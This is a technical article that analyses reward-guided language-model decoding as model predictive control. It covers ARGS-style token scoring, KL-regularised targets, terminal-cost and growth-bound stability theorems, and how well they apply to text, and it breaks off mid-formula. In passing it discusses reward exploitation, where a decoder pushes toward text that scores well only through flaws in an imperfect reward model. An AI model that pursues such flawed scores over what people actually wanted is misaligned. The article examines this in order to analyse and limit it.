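# Reward-Guided Decoding as Model Predictive Control: Short Lookahead, Reward Exploitation and Terminal Values

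## How a reward model steers text one token at a time

Reward-guided decoding controls what a language model writes without changing the model. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler picks one, and the loop repeats with the longer text. Reward-guided decoding adds a reward model to this loop. The reward model scores possible continuations, and the decoder shifts its choice toward those with high scores.

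The procedure has the form of model predictive control (MPC), which engineers use to run chemical plants and oil refineries. An MPC controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, and then plans again. Control theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, planning this way gives good behaviour in the long run. The more closely reward-guided decoding matches MPC, the more of that theory applies to text.

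### Two ways to use a reward model

The base model, π_ref, is the frozen language model that supplies the next-token probabilities. The prefix, s, consists of the prompt and the tokens generated so far, and π_ref(v | s) is the base model's probability for token v after that prefix.

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually train it on comparisons. People see two complete responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then minimises

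−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead. The result is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, trained one on 112,000 comparisons of assistant replies, and it ranked 74.58% of the validation pairs the way the human labellers had. A decoder that maximises such a score perfectly is still maximising a score that disagrees with people on about a quarter of those pairs.

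*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts methods by the stage at which they use the reward model. In training, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights until its responses score well. At inference, the weights stay fixed and the reward influences the choice of text. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre et al., 2026) describes this second option as adding an external controller to a given system. The main trade-off is between computation and flexibility. A retrained model runs at normal speed but has one reward built into it, as *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) points out. A steered model can switch rewards from one request to the next, but it needs extra scoring every time it writes.

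### The distribution that steering aims at

Both routes can pursue the same objective. For a prompt x, it asks for the distribution q over complete responses that maximises

E_{y∼q}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under q of log( q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It is zero when q equals the base model's distribution and grows as q moves probability onto responses that the base model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best q would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which might score well because of a flaw in the reward model.

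This problem has an exact solution, which Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give in the form

q\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's base-model probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one.

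Z(x) is also what makes q\* so hard to sample from. The numerator is cheap to compute for any single response, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a length of 128 tokens allow more than 10^576 responses. Writing the text token by token does not avoid the sum. The exact probability of the next token is

q\*(v | s) ∝ π_ref(v | s) · E[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ],

where the average runs over every completion y that the base model might write after s and v. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, make the same point: the next-token distribution requires marginalising over all future tokens, which is intractable. A reward model trained on whole responses does not supply this average. A decoder can estimate it by generating full continuations for each candidate token, but, as *GenARM* (2024) notes, that raises the cost of inference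 substantially.

### One step of the rule

ARGS takes a shortcut. Instead of averaging over completions, it applies the reward model to the unfinished text as it stands. One step runs as follows:

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and the decoder keeps the k most probable tokens.
2. The decoder appends each of these to the prefix, which gives k slightly longer prefixes, and the reward model scores each one.
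3. Each candidate receives the total log π_ref(v | s) + w · r(s, v), where w is a weight that the user sets.
4. The decoder either takes the candidate with the highest total (the greedy version) or samples one with probability proportional to exp(total/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is.
5. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the next step begins.

Suppose the prompt is "Can I mix bleach and vinegar?" and the response is still empty. Let k = 3, w = 1.5 and τ = 1, with invented probabilities and rewards:

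| Candidate | Base probability | Log-probability | Reward of extended prefix | Total | Chance if sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | −0.916 | 0.2 | −0.616 | 30.7% |
| No | 0.24 | −1.427 | 0.9 | −0.077 | 52.7% |
| It | 0.16 | −1.833 | 0.4 | −1.233 | 16.6% |

Greedy decoding would write "Yes" without the reward, but adding the reward gives "No" the highest total. "No" overtakes "Yes" only when the weight w exceeds about 0.73, because its higher reward then outweighs its lower probability. The reward model has scored a question followed by the single word "No" here, although it was trained only on complete responses.

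The probabilities in the last column are easy to compute because their normalising sum has only three terms. But Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that nothing so far shows that the resulting text follows q\*, or even comes close to it. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had earlier used a similar token-by-token scheme, but they trained their reward model to predict the final reward from every prefix, so its training at least included unfinished text. Their reward model also reuses its earlier computations, so each step processes only the newly added token.

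In tests on LLaMA-7B, a small open model, Khanov and colleagues used w = 1.5 and k = 10, so each token required ten reward-model scores. Average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. The same reward model was used for steering and measurement, so this figure shows that the decoder raised the score used to steer it. GPT-4, used as a separate judge on 300 prompts, rated the steered response better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons.

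As the weight w increased, average reward rose to a point and then fell. Under the exact distribution q\*, expected reward can never fall as β shrinks and the reward counts for more, because its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The drop is therefore a sign that high scores for partial text do not reliably lead to a high score for the finished text. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term rewards.

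### The same step as model predictive control

A home heating controller might use the current temperatures, a weather forecast and electricity prices to compute the cheapest heating schedule that keeps the house comfortable for the next twelve hours. It carries out only the first hour of that schedule, then measures again and computes a new schedule for the next twelve hours. It repeats this every hour.

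A schedule that lets the walls go cold in hour twelve looks cheap because the cost of reheating them falls in hour thirteen, outside the window. Engineers correct for this by adding a terminal cost, a penalty that depends on the condition of the house at the end of the window. Reversing its sign gives a terminal value W, a score for the final state that stands in for everything after it.

In general, an MPC controller in state s_t chooses the actions a_t, …, a_{t+N−1} that maximise

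W(s_{t+N}) − Σ ℓ(s_i, a_i),

where the sum runs over the N steps of the window and ℓ is the stage cost, the charge for each step inside it. The controller carries out the first m actions and plans again. N is the lookahead and m, which is at most N, is the commitment. Each part has a counterpart in decoding:

| Part of MPC | Heating a house | Reward-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperatures of rooms and walls | The prefix |
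| Action | Heater setting for one hour | The next token, or a distribution over next tokens |
| Dynamics | A physical model of heat loss, approximately right | Append the token to the prefix: deterministic and exactly known |
| Stage cost ℓ | Electricity and discomfort | β times the divergence from the base model's next-token distribution |
| Terminal value W | Worth of the heat left in the walls | Score of the prefix at the end of the lookahead |
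| Lookahead N | 12 hours | Tokens considered before scoring; 1 in the ARGS rule |
| Commitment m | 1 hour | Tokens fixed before planning again; 1 in the ARGS rule |

The stage-cost row works because the KL penalty on whole responses splits exactly into per-token terms. As Entesari and colleagues explain, the KL divergence between two distributions over responses equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with prefixes drawn from the steered model. The reward does not split this way. It is available only when the text is complete, so a lookahead that stops earlier includes no reward and has to use W in its place.

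Now set N = m = 1. The controller chooses a distribution p over the next token to maximise

Σ_v p(v) · r(s, v) − β · KL( p ‖ π_ref(· | s) ).

This is the whole-response objective applied to a single token, and its solution has the same form: p(v) ∝ π_ref(v | s) · exp( r(s, v)/β ). With w = 1/β and τ = 1, this is exactly the ARGS sampling rule, and the restriction to k candidates limits the allowed actions. The bleach example, with w = 1.5, corresponds to β = 2/3. The greedy version also fits, with a slightly different stage cost. Dividing its total score by w gives r(s, v) + β log π_ref(v | s), so the stage cost is −β log π_ref(v | s), which is high for tokens to which the base model assigns low probability.

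The one-token rule is thus MPC with the shortest possible lookahead, and its terminal value, W, is the reward model's score of unfinished text. The stage cost only keeps the decoder close to the base model, so W is the only source of information about where the text is heading.

Other decoders fit the same scheme with different settings. Best-of-n sampling writes n complete responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, so N and m both equal the full length and W is the actual reward. Mudgal and colleagues keep N = m = 1 but replace the raw reward with a learned prediction of the final reward. Their blockwise variant chooses among blocks of M tokens, so N = m = M.

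### Who has drawn the comparison

Khanov and colleagues present ARGS as a form of search. Others have explicitly linked decoding to MPC, though usually for a decoder that differs from the one-token rule in an important way.

*Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies model predictive control to steps of reasoning. Its decoder samples several continuations a few steps long, reweights the candidates for the current step by the probability the language model assigns to those continuations, keeps one, and repeats. The language model's own probabilities take the place of a reward model.

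Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to the vocabulary of model predictive control in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*. In their formulation, the state is the prefix, the transitions are deterministic, the horizon moves, and the controller may execute the first few actions of each plan. They observe that text generation doesn't require learning a model of the dynamics, and that the frozen language model can propose the candidate plans. Their local planning problem adds up the rewards inside the window and has no terminal value, which is close to the reverse of ARGS. This suits tasks such as translation, where each finished sentence can be scored separately. Their final method also departs from the textbook control loop by storing high-scoring pieces of earlier attempts and regenerating the text around them.

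*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sampling version of MPC called model predictive path integral control, which tries many random action sequences and averages them with weights that grow exponentially with reward. The actions are small numerical changes to the network's internal vector just before it becomes token probabilities. The method drops the moving window and optimises over the full response each time, because fixing the first tokens early makes the candidate responses less diverse. It therefore needs no terminal value, but it must generate complete responses on every round. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) adapts the same sampling idea to language agents acting in an environment. The next observation there is uncertain, so the planner needs a world model to predict it, whereas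 the dynamics of plain text are known exactly.

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) puts MPC into a dynamic-programming framework that allows arbitrary states and actions, including discrete problems that end after finitely many steps, such as writing a response. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) applies rollout, a related technique, to text. The method searches over the next several words, estimates the rest by finishing the sequence with greedy decoding, and keeps only the first word of the best plan. It therefore has a lookahead of N > 1, a commitment of m = 1 and a terminal value computed from an actual completion. However, it maximises the probability of the whole sequence under the language model and does not use a reward model.

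## What model predictive control guarantees

Because an MPC controller keeps replanning, the path the system takes can differ from every plan the controller made. Control engineers call a plan "open-loop" and the path that results from replanning "closed-loop". Much of MPC theory concerns the difference between the two, because plans that are each optimal over their own window can together produce a very poor path.

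### How a short lookahead fails

In most of this theory, the controller must bring the state x to a target, here 0, and keep it there. The system moves from x to f(x, u) when the controller takes action u. The stage cost ℓ(x, u) is zero when the system rests at the target and positive everywhere else. Control theorists minimise costs, so they work with the terminal cost F = −W.

In this example, the state is a single number, with f(x, u) = 2x + u and ℓ(x, u) = x² + 3u². The state doubles at every step without action, and ℓ penalises action heavily. The lookahead is N = 2, the commitment is m = 1 and the terminal cost is zero. The second action in each plan affects the state only after the window, so the controller sets it to zero. From x = 1 it then minimises (1 + 3u²) + (2 + u)², which gives u = −0.5 and a next state of 1.5. Repeating the calculation gives 2.25, then 3.375, and the state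 grows without bound even though every plan is optimal over its two steps.

Longer lookaheads cure the problem in this system:

| Lookahead N | Next state from x = 1 | Total cost of the closed-loop path from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | infinite |
| 2 | 1.50 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.86 | 18.54 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 10.49 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 10.30 |
| unlimited | 0.45 | 10.29 |

The last column gives the closed-loop cost, which is the infinite sum of the stage costs along the path the system actually takes. V_∞(x) is the smallest closed-loop cost that any controller could achieve from x, and here V_∞(1) = 10.29. Both quantities use the designer's stage cost, so a low closed-loop cost is only as meaningful as that choice of stage cost.

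The target is asymptotically stable if paths that start near it stay near it and eventually converge to it. Checking every path is impractical for most systems, so control theorists look for a Lyapunov function. This is a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every closed-loop step that starts away from the target. The standard analogy is the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still. In MPC, the obvious candidate is V_N(x), the cost of the best N-step plan from x. In the failing example, V_2 rises from 4 at x = 1 to 9 at x = 1.5, so it is not a Lyapunov function.

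When states and actions are limited, a controller can also reach a state from which no plan stays within the limits. Suppose that u must lie between −1 and 1, and x between −5 and 5. From x = 0.9, u = −1 would bring the state down to 0.8, but the two-step controller chooses u = −0.45 and moves to 1.35. Above 1, the state grows even with u = −1. The controller's next action takes the state to 2.025, and from there applying u = −1 twice leads to 3.05 and then 5.1, so no two-step plan stays within the limits. A controller has recursive feasibility if the existence of a permitted plan now guarantees that one will exist at every later step.

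### The terminal-cost theorem

A suitable terminal cost rules out both failures when every plan must also end in a terminal set, which is a region around the target. The theorem needs the following premises.

1. The model is exact. After action u in state x, the system really is in state f(x, u).
2. The stage cost is never negative, and it exceeds some positive amount that grows with the distance from the target. The terminal cost is never negative and is zero at the target.
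3. From every state x in the terminal set, some permitted action u keeps the system in the terminal set and satisfies F(f(x, u)) + ℓ(x, u) ≤ F(x).
4. At least one permitted plan exists at the start.
5. The controller finds the cheapest plan.
6. V_N(x) shrinks to zero as x approaches the target.

The guarantee depends mainly on premise 3, which requires some next step to lower the terminal cost by at least the stage cost. In terms of the terminal value, this sequential improvement condition is W(f(x, u)) − ℓ(x, u) ≥ W(x), meaning that some next step keeps the terminal value, net of stage cost, at least as high as before.

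The proof compares two consecutive plans. Let u_0, …, u_{N−1} be the actions in the best plan from x. They take the system through the states x_0 = x, x_1, …, x_N, where x_N is in the terminal set.

1. The controller executes u_0. Because the model is exact, the system arrives at x_1, as planned.
2. Shift the old plan by one step. The remaining actions u_1, …, u_{N−1} are still permitted, and they still lead from x_1 to x_N. They cover only N − 1 steps.
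3. Append one move. Premise 3 supplies an action u_N that takes the system from x_N to some x_{N+1}, also in the terminal set. The result is a permitted N-step plan from x_1, which establishes recursive feasibility.
4. Compare the costs. The new plan no longer includes the stage cost ℓ(x_0, u_0), and it replaces F(x_N) with ℓ(x_N, u_N) + F(x_{N+1}). Premise 3 makes the replacement no more expensive than the original. The new plan therefore costs at most V_N(x) − ℓ(x_0, u_0).
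5. The best plan from x_1 can't cost more than this one, so V_N(x_1) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u_0).

The optimal cost thus falls at every step by at least the stage cost just incurred, which makes V_N a Lyapunov function. Summing this inequality over all steps also shows that the closed-loop cost from x is at most V_N(x), the cost of the first plan.

Without a terminal cost, a controller with one-step lookahead lets the state of the toy system double. Adding the terminal cost F(x) = 12x² makes the same controller nearly optimal, if we ignore the limits on x and u for now. From x = 1 it picks u = −1.6, and the state falls to 0.4. The optimal cost of the one-step problem then drops from 10.6 to about 1.70, a fall of 8.90, which is more than the stage cost of 8.68. The closed-loop cost is 10.33, below the guaranteed bound of 10.6 and less than half a percent above the optimum.

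In this system, a multiple of x² satisfies premise 3 when the factor is at least 10.29, which is also the optimal cost. A smaller factor understates the cost of the rest of the path. The premise is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Any factor above 3 stabilises the one-step controller, although the proof doesn't cover factors below 10.29. Overstating the future cost keeps this system stable but raises the cost actually incurred. As the factor grows without limit, the controller comes closer to moving the state to 0 in one step, and the cost approaches 13, compared with the optimal 10.29.

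When the limits on x and u apply again, the states between −0.625 and 0.625 can serve as the terminal set, because the action −1.6x is permitted throughout this region and keeps the state inside it. Each controller must be able to reach the terminal set within its lookahead, so a one-step controller can start from any state up to about 0.81 in size, and a two-step controller from any state up to about 0.91. From 0.9, the two-step controller must now take an action close to the limit, and it avoids the trap that caught the earlier controller. The terminal cost already secures stability here, and extra steps of lookahead instead enlarge the set of possible starting states.

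Step 5 uses optimality only to show that the next plan costs no more than the shifted one. A controller with an imperfect optimiser therefore keeps the decrease in cost if it uses the shifted plan whenever it finds no plan with a lower cost. The proof also works for a controller that replans only every m steps. The controller shifts the plan by m steps and appends m moves, and the cost falls by at least the sum of the stage costs for the m steps between replans.

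*Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne et al., 2000) is the classic survey of these conditions. Later work has often tried to avoid them because they require constructing F and the terminal set before the controller runs. In *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for avoiding them in a problem about routing goods through a network: a terminal set reduces the range of starting states the controller can handle unless the lookahead is long, and a terminal cost makes it much harder to estimate how far the controller falls short of the optimum.

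### Guarantees without a terminal cost

The table for the toy system suggests another route. With N = 3 and no terminal cost, the controller works, though not very well. In the first step, its optimal cost falls by 2.09, from 7.86 to 5.77, which is only about 42% of the stage cost of 4.92.

Partial coverage turns out to be enough. The relaxed dynamic programming inequality demands only that

V_N(x) ≥ V_N(x⁺) + α · ℓ(x, u),

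where u is the action that the controller takes, x⁺ is the state that follows, and α is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. The terminal-cost theorem delivers α = 1. For smaller values, Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, prove the performance bound by adding up the inequality along the closed-loop path. The values of V_N cancel in pairs, and α times the closed-loop cost is at most V_N at the starting state. Since V_N simply omits the costs beyond step N, it is at most V_∞. Therefore

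closed-loop cost from x ≤ V_∞(x) / α.

The number α is the suboptimality index. *Predictive Control Algorithms* (Braun, Pannek and Worthmann, 2014) interprets α = 0.5 as limiting the controller to at most double the optimal cost. For the toy system with N = 3, the bound is 10.29/0.42, or about 24.3, and the actual cost is 18.54.

In the toy system α follows from a short calculation because everything scales with x². For other systems the problem is to find a value of α that holds in every state without simulating every path. The key is a growth bound. Let ℓ\*(x) be the cheapest stage cost available in state x, whatever happens afterwards. The growth bound requires numbers γ_i such that the best i-step plan from any state satisfies

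V_i(x) ≤ γ_i · ℓ\*(x).

If a single constant γ works for every i, the lowest total cost of reaching the target is at most γ times the lowest possible cost of the first step. A state with a low stage cost therefore cannot require a large cost later. A controller with no terminal cost needs this bound because it ignores costs beyond its horizon.

In *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010) derive a value of α from the growth bound by considering the worst case. They treat the stage costs along an optimal plan and the optimal cost after replanning as unknowns, list the inequalities these must satisfy, and ask how little the optimal cost could fall.

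The case N = 3, m = 1 and γ = 2 is small enough to solve by hand. If the costs are scaled so that the first stage cost is 1, and the other two are a and b, the growth bound gives 1 + a + b ≤ 2 for the whole plan and a + b ≤ 2a for its last two steps. After the first step, the growth bound limits the new optimal cost to at most 2a. The new optimal cost is also at most a + 2b, because the controller could follow the old plan for one more step, after which the growth bound limits the remaining cost to 2b. The smallest fall in cost that all four inequalities allow occurs at a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. The old plan then has a cost of 2 and the new one a cost of 4/3, so the fall is 2/3 of the first stage cost and α = 2/3.

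For general N, with m = 1 and a constant γ, the same reasoning leads to

α = 1 − (γ − 1)^N / ( γ^(N−1) − (γ − 1)^(N−1) ).

When γ = 2 this simplifies to 1 − 1/(2^(N−1) − 1):

| Lookahead N | α for γ = 2 | Largest possible ratio of closed-loop cost to optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no bound |
| 3 | 0.667 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0.968 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 1.01 |

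The guarantee improves quickly once it exists. Each extra step of lookahead roughly halves the remaining gap. For larger γ, however, it takes much longer to appear. In the form that Schurig and colleagues use, α is positive when

N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / ( ln γ − ln(γ − 1) ).

That means N = 9 for γ = 5, N = 23 for γ = 10 and N = 460 for γ = 100. For large γ, the required lookahead grows like γ ln γ.

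These numbers are often pessimistic for a particular system. The toy system has γ = 10.29, so the formula gives a lookahead of 24 when 3 is enough. The formula is pessimistic because it covers every system with the same growth bound. For m = 1, if the sequence γ_i meets a mild consistency condition and the formula gives a negative α, the controller fails to stabilise at least one system that satisfies the growth assumption. A less pessimistic formula would need more information about the system.

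How the costs behave on the way to the target also matters. Suppose that from any state some sequence of actions keeps the stage cost after n steps to at most C · σⁿ · ℓ\*(x). Here C ≥ 1 is the overshoot, which allows the cost to rise at first, and σ < 1 sets how fast it decays. If C = 1, the cost need never rise, and α = 1 − σ^N is positive for every lookahead. If the overshoot is large, α may not be positive for a short lookahead even when decay is very fast, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead avoids temporary rises in cost. Grüne and colleagues note that the designer can sometimes reduce this effect by changing the stage cost.

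To apply these guarantees, an engineer has to establish the growth bound for a real system. Any workable controller provides one, since the optimal cost cannot exceed the cost of a known plan. Schurig and colleagues slow down the known optimal routing rule for a network without capacity limits until it respects the limits, which gives them an explicit γ. Braun and colleagues estimate the bound numerically for an electrical generator. They place a grid over the permitted states, compute a good plan from each grid point for a range of lookaheads, divide its cost by ℓ\*(x) and keep the largest ratio. They do not check the states between the grid points.

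Recursive feasibility also requires an assumption separate from the growth bound. Pannek and Worthmann assume that every permitted state has at least one action leading to another permitted state, and they stress that finding a set of states with this property is hard. The routing problem meets this requirement because leaving the goods where they are is always allowed.

### Committing to several moves

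Replanning after every step seems like the cautious choice, since it uses the newest information. The bound behaves differently. With a constant γ and a commitment of m steps, the formula of the Grüne group becomes

α = 1 − (γ − 1)^N / [ ( γ^(N−m) − (γ − 1)^(N−m) ) · ( γ^m − (γ − 1)^m ) ].

Swapping m and N − m leaves this unchanged, so committing to one step and committing to all but one give the same value. The best value lies in the middle. The smallest lookahead that gives a positive α therefore depends strongly on the commitment:

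| Growth constant γ | Smallest N with m = 1 | Smallest N with m about N/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 23 | 14 |
| 20 | 60 | 28 |
| 100 | 460 | 138 |

A shorter paper by Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), also titled *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, proves that with m = N/2 the required lookahead grows only in proportion to γ, at a rate of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The paper's motivation is control over an unreliable network, where the controller can send a whole plan at once and the machine follows it until a new one arrives. The commitment then varies with the state of the network. For systems whose costs decay exponentially in the sense above, any commitment from 1 to N − 1 gives an α at least as large as m = 1 does, so a guarantee for replanning at every step still holds when messages are lost.

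The reason is that the relaxed inequality has to hold after every step when m = 1, but only over each block of five steps when m = 5. V_N may rise within a block if it falls over the whole block. In Pannek and Worthmann's example, a two-dimensional linear system with N = 3, the optimal cost falls by too little or even rises after one step from some of 128 starting points on a circle. After two steps, it has fallen from all of them.

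Longer commitment doesn't always help. The 2010 paper by Grüne and colleagues contains a counterexample in which the stage cost can be 1.24, 1.14 and 1.04 times ℓ\*(x) over three successive steps and then drops to zero. With N = 4, the formula gives α ≈ 0.010 for m = 1 and α ≈ −0.006 for m = 2, so lengthening the commitment from one step to two removes the guarantee. These costs do not decay exponentially from the start, and the theorem about varying commitments does not cover them.

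The formula also does not account for the lack of feedback between replans, which leaves disturbances and model errors uncorrected until the next plan. Pannek and Worthmann therefore recommend using long commitments only as a fallback. Their algorithm tests the relaxed inequality for one step, then for two, and so on, and commits to the smallest number of steps that passes. Another version replans inside a block whenever the new plan still meets the inequality for the block as a whole.

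This safeguard was hardly needed for the generator. Braun and colleagues work in continuous time, where the bound required a lookahead of 2.6 time units if the controller replanned every 0.05 units, and 1.25 if it committed to half of each plan. With a lookahead of 1.25, the algorithm still replanned every 0.05 units, and the inequality held each time. Direct checks on the grid of states showed that a lookahead of 0.45 was enough for replanning at that rate. The bound's figure of 2.6 is larger mostly because of cases the growth bound could not rule out. In continuous time, the formula's α goes to minus infinity as the time between replans shrinks to zero, but nothing in the experiment suggests that frequent replanning did any harm.

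### A weighted tail as terminal cost

The growth-bound approach avoids building a terminal cost but needs a long lookahead. In 2010, Grüne and colleagues considered a compromise that multiplies the last stage cost in the window by a weight ω ≥ 1. For a system that can reach the target in one step at a cost of γ = 2, with N = 2 and m = 1, the weight ω = 1.5 raises α from 0 to 2/3, and ω = 2 raises it to 1. The extra weight stands in for the costs beyond the window. However, the weighted V_N can exceed V_∞, in which case α = 1 no longer means that the closed loop is optimal.

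In November 2026, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, extended the idea from one step to a whole tail. Their controller plans N + M steps. It charges the ordinary stage cost for the first N steps and λ times the stage cost for the last M. Because the tail is part of the same optimisation, the effect is the same as planning N steps with the terminal cost

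F(x) = λ · V_M(x),

where V_M is the cost of the best M-step plan without any weighting. Nobody has to design this function in advance.

To see that λ · V_M works as a terminal cost, suppose that an M-step controller satisfies the relaxed inequality with some α, so that V_M falls by at least α · ℓ at each step. If λ ≥ 1/α, then λ · V_M falls by at least the full stage cost ℓ, which is premise 3 of the terminal-cost theorem.

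In the toy system, a tail of M = 3 has α = 0.42, so λ must be at least 2.36. The terminal cost becomes 18.5x², which exceeds the required 10.29x². With N = 1, the closed-loop cost from x = 1 is 10.72, compared with 10.49 for the plain controller with the same total of four steps. The weighting therefore slightly worsens performance here, but it allows the terminal-cost proof to apply.

The relaxed inequality usually holds only near the target, in a region Ω where V_M(x) is at most some number β. The standard theorem requires every plan to end in Ω. Perez and colleagues show that the controller can instead tell from the plan's cost whether it ends there. If the best plan is outside Ω after N steps, it was also outside at every earlier step, because if it had entered, the M-step controller could have kept it inside at a lower cost than leaving. Each step outside Ω costs at least some amount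 d > 0, and the tail costs more than λβ, so such a plan costs more than Nd + λβ.

Turning this around gives the certified region, the set of all starting states whose optimal weighted cost is at most

Nd + λβ.

From any such state, the optimal plan is in Ω after N steps, even though no constraint forces it there. By the shift-and-append argument, the optimal cost then falls, so it stays below the threshold and the next state is also in the certified region. Recursive feasibility therefore holds without imposing a terminal set or assuming that every permitted state has a safe continuation.

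Raising λ enlarges the certified region. In the limit, the region covers every state from which some permitted N-step plan reaches the interior of Ω, where V_M is strictly below β. A larger λ also weakens the performance guarantee. The closed-loop cost is at most the optimal weighted cost at the start, which is at most λ · V_∞(x).

The numerical example has two state variables, one of which doubles at each step if the controller does nothing. With M = 6 and N = 10, α = 0.7608, β = 2.8828 and d = 0.0111. The smallest permitted weight is 1.3144, and with it the closed-loop cost is at most 31% above the optimum for every state in the certified region. The certified region keeps growing as the weight increases to 10,000. At that weight the general bound permits a cost 10,000 times the optimum, so it guarantees little beyond stability for the states added at the edge. The optimal weighted cost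 from a given state may provide a much tighter limit, and the controller already computes it when making its first plan.

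## Which premises hold for text

Most of the control theorems concern a system that should settle at a target. A response has no obvious target to settle at, and it is rewarded only once it is complete. Some premises still hold for text. One is that the model is exact, which is closer to true for text than for almost any machine.

### An exact model

A decoder has an exact model of its dynamics. Each step appends a token to the prefix, as in *From r to Q* (2024), and nothing else alters the prefix, so the system always reaches the state the plan predicted. By contrast, an engineer's model of a chemical reactor is always slightly wrong, and much of practical control deals with the resulting error. A decoder also has a permitted plan from the start, provided that any token may follow any prefix.

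When the action is a probability distribution over next tokens, as in the KL-regularised version, the decoder can compute how likely each next prefix is but cannot predict which one will be sampled. The comparison of consecutive plans then holds only on average, and a single response can do worse. Even when the decoder can predict the next prefix exactly, that prediction gives no information about how good the finished text will be.

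### No place to settle, and no cost for being elsewhere

The target of an MPC controller can be a set of states. Grüne and colleagues require that the controller can stay in the set forever at zero cost, and that the lowest available stage cost, ℓ\*, grows with distance from the set. Unfinished text can't meet the first requirement, because every token makes the prefix longer and so no prefix recurs. Finished text can meet it, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models the end-of-sequence token as a step into an absorbing state, where nothing changes and there is no further reward.

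Reaching this set only means that the text has ended, whether it is a correct answer or a page of gibberish. Narrowing the target to finished responses with an acceptable score makes it more useful, but every bad finished response is then a state outside the target that decoding cannot leave.

The stage cost is a bigger problem. The reward is zero until the end-of-sequence token, so the KL penalty is the only stage cost before then. A decoder that copies the base model's next-token probabilities incurs no KL penalty, however bad the text is, so ℓ\* is zero at every prefix.

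Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne (2021), in *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC*, allow a stage cost that vanishes away from the target if the cost is "detectable". This requires a storage function S with

S(f(x, u)) ≤ S(x) − ε · σ(x) + ℓ(x, u),

where σ(x) measures the distance from the target, ε is a positive constant, and S is never negative and at most a fixed multiple of σ. At any step without cost, S must fall by at least ε · σ(x). Since S can't fall below zero, no system can stay away from the target forever without paying.

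A bad finished response violates this condition, because S would have to fall while the state stayed the same. If all finished responses count as the target, the condition holds under a limit of T tokens, with S proportional to the number of tokens still allowed. The theorem then guarantees that the text will end, which the limit already ensures. It also bounds the cost, but for a lookahead of at most T tokens this bound is more than T times the largest penalty the final reward can impose, so every possible response satisfies it.

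### Tokens that cannot be erased

The guarantees without a terminal cost rest on the growth bound, under which the controller can repair any mistake at a cost proportional to how bad the mistake looks now. In the routing problem of Schurig and colleagues, without capacity limits, the optimal cost is finite from every starting state exactly when every vertex has a path to the goal. Goods at the wrong depot can still travel on from there. Prefixes form a tree, in which each token leads into one branch and no edge leads back or across. If a branch contains no acceptable completion, nothing the decoder writes later will help. (A decoder that can delete tokens and backtrack is a different system.)

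Whether a token is reparable depends on the reward. In the bleach example, the opening "Yes" is reparable if the reward model scores the whole answer, because the response can continue "Yes, but the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, so never do it." The repair takes a few extra tokens and may add some divergence from the base model. Suppose instead that the user wants a bare JSON object, and the reward is 1 if a strict parser accepts the whole response and 0 otherwise. The opening token "Sure" is then irreparable, because the parser will reject every completion. A length limit can also make a token irreparable late in a response, when too few tokens remain for a correction.

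Even a reward model that charged for mistakes at every token would not rescue the growth bound if the mistakes were permanent. Köhler and colleagues restate the formula for α, the suboptimality index, for growth constants γ_i that vary with the number of steps:

α = 1 − (γ_N − 1) · P / (Q − P),

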